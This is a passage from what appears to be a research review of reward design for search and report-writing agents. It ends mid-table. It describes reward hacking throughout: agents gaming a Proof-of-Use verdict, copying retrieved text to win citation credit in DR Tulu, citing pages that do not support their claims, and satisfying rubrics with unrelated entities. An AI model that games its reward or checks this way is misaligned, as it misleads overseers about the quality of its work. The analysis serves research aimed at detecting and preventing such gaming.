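Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, describe a more extreme narrowing as a general problem with rewarding only correct answers. Citing Nguyen and colleagues (2025), they write that tool use rises sharply during training while the reward falls. They attribute this to reward hacking and say the agent repeats identical tool calls, but a falling reward fits the definition of collapse better. To address the problem, they had GPT-4.1 label each search as new or redundant and made the reward for a correct answer depend on those labels.

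### Do agents use what they retrieve?

Ma and colleagues show the second sign, insensitivity to evidence, in one example. They replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else. Proof-of-Use marked the response as unhelpful and wrote that it would try another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as robust across queries and steps, but they give no counts, and the example doesn't show whether DeepResearcher's final answer changed. They also don't compare these results with the model before training.

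Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, provide figures for a related question: does the reasoning that an agent writes after a search make proper use of the results? They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge this, and it agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples. They also checked whether the final answer appeared in the reasoning just before it. The table shows averages over seven test sets, in percent:

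| Agent | Exact match | Reasoning uses the results | Answer appears in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |

The two agents were about equally accurate, but the one trained with a format reward used its search results in its written reasoning much less often. It tended to go straight from the retrieved text to another query, and to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer. This is the best evidence here that rewarding correct answers and format allows searches that play no visible part in the reasoning.

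DeSA, which Wang and colleagues first trained to retrieve the gold answer, used its search results even less often on HotpotQA. A Claude model judged that the reasoning used the results in 16.0% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter DeSA, 23.6% for Search-R1 with the format reward and 56.4% for plain Search-R1. Rewarding an agent for finding evidence evidently doesn't ensure that the agent uses that evidence in its reasoning.

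These figures cover only written reasoning, though. The retrieved text stays in the agent's context and can influence the answer even if the agent writes nothing about it. To detect that influence, a researcher has to change the text. *CUE-R* (2026) removes a passage to test whether the agent needed it, replaces it with a related but unhelpful one to test whether the agent is easily misled, and duplicates it to test sensitivity to repetition.

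*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses such edits only for evaluation, so the agent cannot train on the test. In one example, a passage gives the birthplace of a museum's founder. Once that passage is removed, the agent can still name the founder but should no longer name the city. Across four kinds of edit that changed the meaning of the evidence, the trained agent responded correctly 69.4% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a comparison agent.

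A model can also be insensitive to evidence before any reinforcement learning. *CARE-3D* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes and had so far learned only from worked examples. Of its 317 wrong answers on one benchmark, 103 stayed the same when the researchers masked the evidence.

Ignoring evidence also earns less reward on hard questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions where some agents retrieved the key evidence and others did not. Agents that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Since the agents could answer so few of these questions from memory, searching without using the results would almost never have earned the outcome reward. Agents have more opportunity to earn it this way on the older question sets that Ma and colleagues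 used.

### Gaming the verdict

An agent can in principle earn a high Proof-of-Use reward without using its evidence. The perturbation test replaces relevant text with unrelated text, or adds text that looks relevant. An agent can pass both versions by writing "yes" whenever the results match its query's topic, and then answer from memory.

The next table applies the formula to some possible rollouts. It uses the example values of α (0.95 early in training and 0.12 later) and assumes a perturbation score of 0.7 for any verdict that depends on the topic or the evidence. Only the first rollout cites evidence that supports its answer.

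| Rollout | Reward early in training | Reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the evidence, right answer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Verdict follows the topic, right answer from memory | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Always writes "yes", right answer from memory | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Verdict follows the topic, wrong answer | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| No search, right answer | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The perturbation score penalizes an agent that always writes "yes", but it does little against one whose verdict depends only on the topic. Early in training, the support score lowers that agent's reward, but the shift to correctness removes most of the difference. Late in training, a wrong answer after a convincing verdict also receives about twice the reward of a right answer without a search.

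Ma and colleagues report no such gaming, and their agent's high accuracy shows that it did not settle for wrong answers. But accuracy is not enough to tell the first rollout in the table from the second. To do that, they would have to change the retrieved text, let the agent finish the rollout, and compare its answers. The agent needs to finish because, as *Bridge Evidence* (2026) shows, each set of results affects the next query as well as the answer, so a passage can matter without containing the answer.

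The perturbation score may also teach bad judgement. A verdict that moves from 0.99 to 0.01 scores 0.98, while a more cautious move from 0.6 to 0.1 scores 0.5, so the agent is rewarded for overconfidence. The added passage need not be true, so the agent can also be rewarded for believing a false claim. *EchoSpec* (2026) found that training on outcome rewards already makes search agents defer more to repeated claims and abstain less often when evidence is missing.

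A matching topic also doesn't mean that the evidence fits the question. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up one payment and then refunds another with the same details. The Search-R1 agent made a similar mistake when it used a passage about the mixtape *Revenge* to answer a question about the single. A verdict of "yes" for that passage would probably have passed the perturbation test.

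Checking the verdict against an outside standard would make it harder to game. *ReSeek* also has its agent judge each search result as useful or not. A separate model scores the result's relevance to the gold answer, and a score of 0.7 or more counts as useful. The agent gains reward if its verdict matches and loses reward if it doesn't. This check works poorly for intermediate steps. In one printed example, the agent has to find the birth date of the creator of the show *Saddle Rash*. The agent needs a page that names the creator, Loren Bouchard, to write its next query, but that page may score low because it doesn't contain the date.

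A checked verdict doesn't guarantee better searching either. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that ReSeek made fewer distinct queries as it trained, and interprets this as increasingly repetitive or shallow search. Greater efficiency could explain some of the fall. Proof-of-Use doesn't penalize repeated queries, since it averages its citation score over the steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that coding agents could similarly rerun the same test command to convince a judge that they were fixing a bug. It addresses this with automatic checks that can only deduct reward, so the agent can't earn anything by satisfying them.

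Another option is to measure how evidence or a tool call affects the answer, without using a verdict. *CARE-3D* rewards evidence according to how much it changes the probability of the correct answer. *TACO* (2026), a method for agents that work with images, compares the answer with and without a tool call and gives misleading calls a negative value. Under either reward, searching for an answer the agent already knows would earn almost nothing. This would remove the reward for sham searches, but also for checking a memory that might be out of date.

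It also matters whether the change makes the prediction more accurate. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for making predictions from patient records. An early version gave a reward whenever altered evidence changed the prediction. It rewarded changes from right to wrong as much as corrections, and the two offset each other, so accuracy did not improve.

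## Copying retrieved text to earn citation credit: DR Tulu

Proof-of-Use requires an agent to give one verdict on each set of search results. For a long report, a developer can check more closely by having a judge model compare every claim with the source it cites. The easiest way for the agent to pass that check is to copy the source. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) give such copying as an example of reward hacking and describe a method for suppressing it, but they don't measure how often their agent copied.

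DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that writes long reports with citations. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities released it in November 2025, and its paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

### Training an agent to write cited reports

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 worked examples, most of them generated by GPT-5. They then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions that need long answers, with eight rollouts per question. The agent can search the web, open pages and search scientific papers. Each snippet it retrieves has an identifier. In its report, the agent puts each supported claim between citation tags that carry the identifier of the supporting snippet.

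Most of the training signal comes from a rubric, which GPT-4.1-mini applies as judge. Three smaller rewards cover format, searching and citations. The search reward is the number of non-empty queries divided by three, capped at 1, so an agent could earn it in full by sending the same query three times.

The finished agent averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks of long answers, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 64.9, and Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open model, averaged 50.0. Much of the lead over Tongyi comes from citations. Half of the score on one benchmark, SQAv2, depends on them, and Tongyi's agent doesn't write any. Without that half of the SQAv2 score, the average lead shrinks from 15.6 points to about 5.8.

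### The citation reward

The program first splits the report into claims. The judge then gives each claim two scores:

- Support is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't.
- Relevance is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim, and 0 otherwise.

For a claim without a citation, relevance counts as 1. Support is 0 if the judge decides that the claim needed a citation, and 1 if it didn't. The program combines the two scores as F1, here 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance), and averages the result over all claims. It also calculates what share of the cited identifiers belong to snippets that the agent really retrieved. This share is 0 if the report cites nothing. The reward is:

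citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of real identifiers

The table applies the formula to several versions of one report. In every version except the last, all the claims need a citation.

| Version of the report | Average F1 | Share of real identifiers | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every claim cites a real snippet that doesn't support it | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
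| Every claim cites a relevant snippet that partly supports it | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Half the claims have full support and half have partial support | 0.83 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Every claim is in the agent's own words and has full support | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Every claim is a word-for-word copy of the snippet it cites | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| One copied sentence, and otherwise only remarks that need no citation | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

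Copying earns no more than a well-supported claim in the agent's own words, but it carries much less risk. A sentence that combines two studies, or draws a conclusion from them, may go slightly beyond what the snippets support. If the judge finds full support for 70% of such sentences, partial support for 20% and none for 10%, and all the snippets are relevant, the average F1 is 0.83 and the reward is 0.9, compared with 1.0 for a report made of copied sentences.

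An agent can also use copied sentences to make up for weak ones, because the program averages over claims. If a report has ten partly supported claims, adding ten copied sentences raises its reward from 0.8 to 0.9 without improving the original claims.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, which adapted this citation reward, it makes up a fifth of the total reward, so the gap between 0.9 and 1.0 would be worth only 0.02. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even that gap would strongly favour a copied report if the reports in the group tied on everything else. In practice, their rubric scores will usually differ too, and those differences can outweigh the gain from copying.

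The DEEPRUBRIC version also checks whether citations are well distributed and properly formatted. Neither criterion penalizes copying, since an agent can spread copied sentences evenly through a report.

### Signs of copying in the printed reports

The evidence that DR Tulu copied is thin. Shao and colleagues mention verbatim copying in one sentence, as an example of something their method can detect and suppress. They attribute it to the agent maximizing citation precision, their name for the relevance score. Neither the paper nor its appendices give a copying rate or make clear how often copying occurred in their own training runs, and none of the printed reports is presented as an example of it.

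The printed reports contain some nearly copied text. One question is how narrow and broad approaches to reporting on corporate social responsibility differ. According to a 26-word snippet, the choice depends partly on views about the intended scope and audience. The trained agent leaves out seven of those words, keeps the other 19 in order, and puts the result between citation tags as a claim.

Later in the same report, the agent cites the same snippet for a claim in its own words, that a narrow approach is "linked to a narrower target audience". This claim goes slightly beyond the snippet, so a strict judge might rate it as only partially supported. Its F1 would then be 0.67, compared with 1 for the near-copy. The reward can therefore favour copying even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

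However, the copying may not have started with reinforcement learning. One of the GPT-5 examples used for fine-tuning includes a 40-word cited passage whose words all come from a 45-word snippet, in the same order. GPT-5 wrote this under instructions to synthesize findings across papers instead of listing them. An agent fine-tuned on thousands of such examples could copy just as much before reinforcement learning began.

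Citation precision on SQAv2 rose from 65.3 after fine-tuning to 90.5 at the end of reinforcement learning, and citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. The agent may have learned to cite more carefully, to copy more, or both. SQAv2 compares claims with the text of their sources, much as the training reward does, so copying would raise both the training reward and the benchmark scores.

In another test, which used 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, a judge checked whether each report had at least one statement about how several sources relate to each other, for example by conflicting or building on one another. Copying can't easily produce such a statement. DR Tulu did much better than Qwen3-8B with the same search tools, but a single statement is enough to pass, so the rest of the report could still be copied.

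A simple program could measure copying directly by comparing each cited claim with its snippet and recording the longest run of shared words, first for the fine-tuned model and then for later versions. If the overlap rose during training with the citation reward but stayed flat without it, that would be good evidence that the reward caused the copying.

Copying can be appropriate, since a reader can easily check a copied sentence and the exact wording sometimes matters. But the report is meant to answer the question, so copying becomes reward hacking when the agent strings snippets together to avoid the risk of drawing its own conclusions.

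### How evolving rubrics work

The method that Shao and colleagues propose against such habits is to keep changing the rubric during training. In Ai2's *DR Tulu* announcement, the developers argue that a fixed rubric can't capture the full range of what makes a long answer good. It also can't list bad habits that appear only once training has started. The method works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question. A language model reads the results and writes a starting rubric, which stays in use throughout training. About 4,000 questions came with a rubric already, and for these the team used that one.
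2. At each training step, the agent writes eight responses to a question. GPT-4.1 receives all eight with their search results and the current rubric, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative criteria describe clear mistakes.
3. The judge scores the same eight responses on the old and new criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The program turns these into a weighted score and updates the agent.
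4. The program then removes any added criterion on which all eight responses scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five with the largest spread of scores. The starting rubric is exempt from this step.

The weighted score is the sum of each criterion's weight times its score, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria with a weight of 1 each and a negative criterion, "copies retrieved text", with a weight of −1. A response that meets all three positive criteria but copies its text scores (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67, the same as a response that meets only two of them in its own words.

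Searching before writing the rubric makes it more specific. Shao and colleagues counted the criteria that state a definite fact the response should contain, instead of just naming a topic to discuss. These made up 56% of the criteria in the search-based starting rubrics and 52% in the evolving ones, compared with 22% in rubrics that a model wrote without searching. Specificity matters for reward hacking because an agent can satisfy a vague criterion such as "discusses benchmarks" with a passing mention or an invented benchmark.

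### Negative criteria for copying and stray code

Shao and colleagues show results for only one example of a negative criterion at work, and it concerns computer code. In a small experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on one request, for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. The model had no search tools. The starting rubric had one criterion, that the response mention the first paper to propose the method.

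Some responses contained Python code instead of a survey. In the printed example, the model writes a program that loads a file of survey responses and compares them, then says the code creates a survey about the subject. Researchers had already seen this behavior in Qwen models. With evolving rubrics, GPT-4.1 detected the code and added a criterion against it. Code then became rarer during training than in a run with only the starting rubric.

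This shows that the method can catch a fault nobody listed in advance, but the example is a single question with a deliberately poor starting rubric. The code also looks more like a habit that the reward failed to discourage than an exploit, since it does nothing to satisfy the rubric's only criterion.

Copied text is harder to detect than Python code because a judge has to compare the response with its source. GPT-4.1 receives the search results when it writes the new criteria, but the judge that applies those criteria receives only the question, the response and one criterion. Given a criterion such as "copies retrieved text word for word", the judge would have to guess from the style. Quoting the copied passage in the criterion would help, but Shao and colleagues don't print any criterion against copying, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 did this.

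The removal step also limits the method, which can suppress copying only while some responses still avoid it. A criterion against copying has the largest spread of scores when four of the eight responses copy. If all eight copy, the spread is zero and the program removes the criterion. The removal does no immediate harm, because a penalty that all eight responses share doesn't change their advantages. GPT-4.1 is also instructed to leave out anything that applies equally to all responses. If the agent already copied in nearly every report after fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 would have little to contrast.

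### Which parts of the reward mattered

Shao and colleagues tested three kinds of fixed rubric, without any evolving criteria. They trained an early fine-tuned version of the agent for 500 steps with each:

| Rubric | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
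| Written for each question without searching | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written for each question after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Search-based rubrics did best on average, but with all three rubrics, the agent gained 7 to 10 points on SQAv2 and almost nothing, or lost ground, on the other three benchmarks. SQAv2 is the benchmark where citations make up half of the score, and the citation reward was active throughout these runs. Much of the early improvement may therefore have come from the citation reward, whichever rubric the team used.

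In runs of 2,500 steps, evolving rubrics also raised the agent's average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over the starting rubrics alone, and the gap widened as training went on. Shao and colleagues attribute this to new knowledge that the agent found in its searches and GPT-4.1 added to the rubrics. They did not test positive and negative criteria separately, so the gain is not evidence that negative criteria reduced copying.

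A cheaper version of the method casts some doubt on how much detecting copying matters for these scores. The team replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu started. To save space, they gave it only the final answers, without the search results, so it couldn't compare the answers with their sources when it wrote new criteria. After 1,000 steps, this agent averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the agent trained with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Either copying was rare enough not to matter, or the benchmarks don't penalize it.

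Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by continuing one run from step 650 to step 1,300, once with the reward and once without it. The average scores were 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. They conclude that the rubrics were responsible for most of the gains. But both agents had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the result shows only that an agent that has learned to cite keeps doing so for a while.

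The main run is consistent with this. The team switched the citation reward off after step 650 because it had levelled off and the many calls to the judge slowed down training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because the agent's citations had got worse, and kept it on until training ended at step 4,000. The agent may have become careless with its sources, or it may have started to write more in its own words and take more risks. Measuring how much its text overlapped with the snippets would distinguish the two explanations.

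A high training reward did not reliably indicate a good agent. A version that skipped the fine-tuning stage earned a higher training reward than the fine-tuned version but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest several reasons, including differences between the training and test rubrics and adaptation to how the training judge scores answers. Within a single run, though, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together.

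### Query rewriters that return the question unchanged

Copying has also been a problem in models that rewrite a user's question before it goes to the search engine. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for this task with GRPO. The reward was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. When they reproduced two earlier methods, the model tended to return the user's question word for word.

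The search engine already handled the original questions well. On HotpotQA, they scored 0.663, while rewrites by the untrained model averaged 0.637. A rollout that copied the question therefore often scored above its group's average, and training reinforced the copying. Wang and colleagues add that many search models have trained on these same datasets and are sensitive to small changes in wording. The prompt in one of the earlier methods also told the model to keep the question if it couldn't find a better version.

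They used a new prompt that encouraged the model to try alternatives and applied a small penalty whenever the output was identical to the question. The penalty is 0.05 in the text but 0.02 in the results table.

| Set-up on HotpotQA | NDCG@10 | Questions returned unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows keeping the question | 0.671 | 49.1% |
| Prompt that encourages alternatives | 0.694 | 4.9% |
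| The same prompt with the penalty | 0.692 | 0.2% |

The prompt accounted for nearly all of the reduction in copying. The penalty removed most of the remaining copies but slightly lowered the score, probably because some questions were already as good as any rewrite.

Wang and colleagues call the copying reward hacking, but it doesn't fit the definition well. Their reward measured what they wanted, good search results, and the model that copied earned less reward than the model that explored. The copying model had settled on a safe choice and stopped exploring. In DR Tulu, by contrast, a fully copied report earns the highest possible citation reward, so more exploration would not lead the agent away from copying.

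The SAGE penalty would not help DR Tulu either, because it applies only to exact copies. A query rewriter can avoid the penalty by changing one word, and the cited claim about corporate reporting left out seven words of the retrieved text.

### A reward that limits how much a model copies

In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) wanted their model to copy text, but only as much as necessary. The model answers questions about long texts already in its prompt and is not a search agent. While reasoning, it can open a special span in which every word it writes must continue an exact passage from the text. This helps because language models often misquote a text after long reasoning, even when they have identified the relevant part.

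The reward gives credit for copying from the passages that contain the evidence. A simple version would encourage the model to copy everything, so Whitecross and Rahimi added three limits.

The first is a cap on credit. The program measures the overlap between a copied span and an evidence passage as character-level F1, and gives full credit once F1 reaches a threshold, which is 0.4 for most question-answering tasks. If the evidence passage has 500 characters, copying 125 of them is enough, because 2 × 125 / (500 + 125) = 0.4. Copying the rest earns nothing more. Copying a 40,000-character text that includes the passage in one span would earn only about 6% of the credit, because so little of the text is evidence.

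The second limit applies to the number of spans. Each task allows a few without penalty, such as four for questions that combine several facts, plus four more for every 1,024 tokens of output. Beyond that, the credit halves for every four extra spans per 1,024 tokens. On a question that combines several facts, a 1,024-token response keeps full credit with eight spans and a quarter of the credit with 16. The third limit reduces the credit for spans of fewer than five characters and for unmatched tags.

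Copying the right evidence also earns much less reward if the answer is wrong. Part of the reward is the geometric mean of the answer score and the evidence score, which is close to zero if either score is. A well-formatted response with perfect evidence and a wrong answer earns 0.44, while the same response with a correct answer earns 1.

Early in training, the model went from copying 20 to 40 spans per response to copying 5 to 7, and the spans it copied overlapped more with the evidence. Removing the evidence reward and its penalties lowered the average score on the validation tasks from 71.3 to 65.5. Whitecross and Rahimi didn't remove the cap or the penalties one at a time, so it is unclear which of them reduced the copying.

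DR Tulu could not use this reward directly because its open questions have no marked evidence passages, but two features would carry over. First, a program can measure overlap between a claim and its snippet without a judge, and could withhold citation credit from claims that share too many words in a row with their source. Second, RecaLLM keeps copied evidence in its reasoning and earns a separate score for its answer. A report writer could likewise attach the exact passage as evidence and state the claim in its own words, so that copying the passage would not count as writing the report.

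## Citing sources that do not support the claim: citation-aware rubric rewards

Many citations in AI-written reports do not support the claims they are attached to, and several studies from 2026 measured how often this happens. *Chaining the Evidence*, from January 2026, introduced Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) to prevent this. CaRR checks whether the cited pages support each step that leads to the answer. Agents trained with it answered more questions correctly and supported more of their steps than agents trained on an outcome reward alone.

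### How citations fail, and how often

Different failures need different checks:

| Failure | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A program that tests the link or looks for it among the search results |
| The agent never opened the source | A program with a log of opened pages |
| The source is on the topic but does not contain the claim | A person or judge model that reads the page |
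| The source supports one step of the answer but not the rest | A person or judge model that also knows which steps the answer needs |

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked ten older commercial systems for invented sources. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of it. By this measure, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%, with OpenAI's Deep Research at 3.5% and the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Some of these links may have been real pages that nobody archived. This failure is also the easiest to fix. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three.

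Search agents often cite pages they haven't opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that five systems cited mostly from search results. That isn't always a fault, since a search result can contain the relevant passage. Opening a page doesn't guarantee a careful reading either. Another agent in the study, QUEST, visited many of its sources but saw only extracts filtered for what it was looking for. *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives search results and opened pages different identifiers and lets the agent cite only the opened pages.

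Checking identifiers cannot show whether a page contains the claim, and Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cited but Not Verified* that unsupported claims were the most common failure. They fetched the pages that 14 models had cited and used a judge model to compare them with the claims. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

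The true figures may be somewhat better. The program applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some it may not have been meant to support. The judge also rejected claims when it was uncertain.

More searching made unsupported citations more common. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support for cited claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cited pages stayed on topic, so a relevance check would not have detected the decline.

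Research systems in which several models pass notes to one another can also lose track of a claim's source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) examined such systems and found that in Nvidia's AI-Q, the model that assembled the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of that model's errors were claims its notes didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or relying on a note that had none. Telling the model to avoid uncited notes and giving it original snippets instead of summaries raised the share of supported claims by about 5 points.

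### A correct answer that skips most of the question

CaRR is designed for questions with many linked conditions. One training question starts with an organization that raises money for three health institutions. One of these is a hospital that later occupied the site of a former religious college. The college was in a former national capital known for its stone buildings. The city's buses connect to an intercity station near a major highway, and a scenic part of that highway later became a separate road. The gold answer is the body that took over this road in the early 1970s, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission.

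An agent trained only on the outcome reward never identified the city. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul, then decided that the transfer of the road was the core of the question. It cited Wikipedia pages about Highway 401 and the Thousand Islands Parkway and gave the right answer, which earned the full reward. An agent trained with CaRR identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited sources for the fundraiser, the hospital, the bus station and the other steps. It took 41 rounds, while the first agent's shortcut took 21.

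A citation reward like DR Tulu's would probably not penalize the shortcut, because it checks the claims the agent makes. An agent that takes the shortcut makes few claims, and each has a plausible source. CaRR instead takes its list of claims from the question.

Skipping the early conditions can be efficient if the developer wants only the answer. In the Kingston question, the last part alone nearly identifies the road. But skipping conditions fails when the last clues fit many candidates. Another question was about the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with research for a novel. The outcome-trained agent couldn't identify the spy, so it named David Ignatius, an American journalist who writes spy novels, and cited a page confirming his nationality. That page supports the final step, but nothing connects Ignatius to the spy. The agent trained with CaRR identified the spy and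 found the right journalist, an Australian.

### The three checks

Before training, a language model splits each question into single-fact statements and replaces every unknown person, place or organization with a placeholder. These are the hidden entities, and E0 is always the final answer. The Kingston question could be split like this:

1. E1 raises money for three health organizations, including E2.
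2. E2 later occupied the site of E3, a former religious college in E4.
3. E4 is known for its stone buildings after a major fire.
4. E4 was once a country's capital.
5. Public transit in E4 connects to an intercity bus station, E5.
6. E5 provides access to a major highway, E6.
7. A scenic section of E6 later became a separate road, E7.
8. E0 took over E7 in the early 1970s.

Each statement is one criterion in the rubric. A judge model reads the agent's final response and looks for a name for every entity. If the response names all the entities in a statement, the judge fills in the names and decides whether the cited pages fully support the statement. A program then starts from E0 and follows shared entities from one supported statement to the next. Only the statements it reaches count towards the score.

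| Response | All entities named | Supported | Connected to the answer | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only the highway, the road and the commission | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Names everything except the bus station | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Names everything | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |

The connection check stops an agent from getting credit for facts about an unrelated city, but it can also be harsh. In the second row, the agent has found Kingston and the right road, but the missing bus station disconnects the first four statements from the answer.

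CaRR catches invented sources because the judge is given only text that the agent retrieved during the rollout. A source that the agent never opened still counts if its search snippet contains the fact. CaRR doesn't check whether each citation is in the right place, since the judge compares every statement with all the cited pages together. An agent could therefore attach the right pages to the wrong sentences without losing reward. The program reads at most 20 cited links to keep the agent from citing everything.

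An agent with the right final answer can also earn credit for entities that differ from those in the original chain, if its sources support them.

### Combining the score with the outcome reward

The rubric score counts only if the final answer is correct:

reward = outcome × (0.7 + 0.3 × rubric score / best rubric score in the group)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If another rollout in the group has a rubric score of 1, the reward for the Kingston shortcut is 0.775.

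How the shortcut affects training depends on the other rollouts in the group. If one rollout of eight takes this shortcut, one completes every step and six give wrong answers, GRPO assigns an advantage of 1.42 to the shortcut, 2.00 to the complete solution and −0.57 to each wrong answer. Training still reinforces the shortcut, though less than the complete solution. If all eight are correct and half take the shortcut, the advantages are −1 for the shortcuts and 1 for the complete solutions. CaRR discourages shortcuts most clearly on questions that the agent can already answer. If every rollout takes the same shortcut, dividing by the group's best score gives them all a reward of 1, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

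### Accuracy and support after training

The CaRR team trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 synthetic questions. Before reinforcement learning, both had learned from 832 worked examples. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of hard search questions, in percent. The agents trained with room for 64,000 tokens of text, and the team tested them with that limit and with twice as much:

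| Training | 4B, 64,000 | 4B, 128,000 | 30B, 64,000 | 30B, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Outcome reward | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Outcome reward and CaRR | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

At the longer limit, the outcome-trained agents did slightly worse than the models they started from. They had learned to make fewer tool calls during training and gained little from the higher limit. The agents trained with CaRR made fewer calls at first, then more and more. This fits the team's explanation that the outcome reward trained agents to stop early.

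The team also counted how many statements the 30-billion-parameter agents supported on questions that all of them had answered correctly. These questions had an average of 10.1 statements:

| Training | Pages cited | All entities named | Supported | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outcome reward | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Outcome reward and CaRR | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

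The cited pages failed to support about 23% of the fully named statements before reinforcement learning, 29% after training on the outcome reward and 20% after training with CaRR. The agent trained with CaRR may have improved partly by adapting to the judge, because the table uses the same checks as its training reward. The agent trained on the outcome reward never trained on these checks, so adaptation to them can't explain its increase in unsupported statements. This increase is the most direct evidence that rewarding only correct answers can weaken citations, but it comes from one pair of agents, and the differences are small.

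### Which parts mattered, and how reliable the judge is

The team removed or changed parts of the method and retrained the 4-billion-parameter agent. Average accuracy at the longer limit was:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 36.6 |
| Without the check for named entities | 34.3 |
| Without the connection check | 31.9 |
| Rubric score weighted at 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 30.8 |
| Rubric score weighted at 0.5 | 32.4 |
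| Rubric score added for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

According to the paper, without the connection check, the agent learned to hack the rubric by finding entities that fit isolated statements but were unrelated to the answer. The paper gives no examples or counts of this behavior, though the lower accuracy is consistent with it.

Rewarding wrong answers hurt performance most, making the agent less accurate than one trained on the outcome reward alone. When a group has few correct answers, a wrong rollout with a good rubric score can have a positive advantage, so training reinforces the whole rollout, including the mistake.

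The team checked the judge's decisions by hand and found it was right about 97.7% of 128 hidden entities and 95.1% of 164 rubric statements, or about 3 and 8 errors. These decisions came from only ten rollouts, so a few unusual rollouts could have shifted the figures. The rollouts also came from the agent before reinforcement learning. The judge may make more mistakes with an agent trained on its verdicts, because training favors any wording that the judge wrongly accepts.

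### Credit for finding each piece of evidence

CaRR gives one score to the whole rollout. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) instead credits the turn in which the agent found each piece of evidence. Its synthetic questions come with a list of the facts needed to answer them. A judge finds the first retrieved text that supports each fact, and the turn that retrieved it gets a share of the process reward. If a question has seven facts and one search is the first to reveal two of them, that search gets 2/7, and later searches get nothing for retrieving the same two facts.

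The program then compares turns from different rollouts that started with the same facts already known. If there are too few such turns, it compares turns with the same number of known facts, and if those are also too few, it compares all turns on the question. It adds half of the resulting advantage to the ordinary advantage for the final answer. A useful search can therefore earn credit in a rollout that ends with a wrong answer. This need not contradict CaRR's result for wrong answers, because the extra credit goes to the useful turn and not to the mistaken conclusion.

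In tests on five benchmarks, the average accuracies were:

| Training | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 27.3 | 30.6 |
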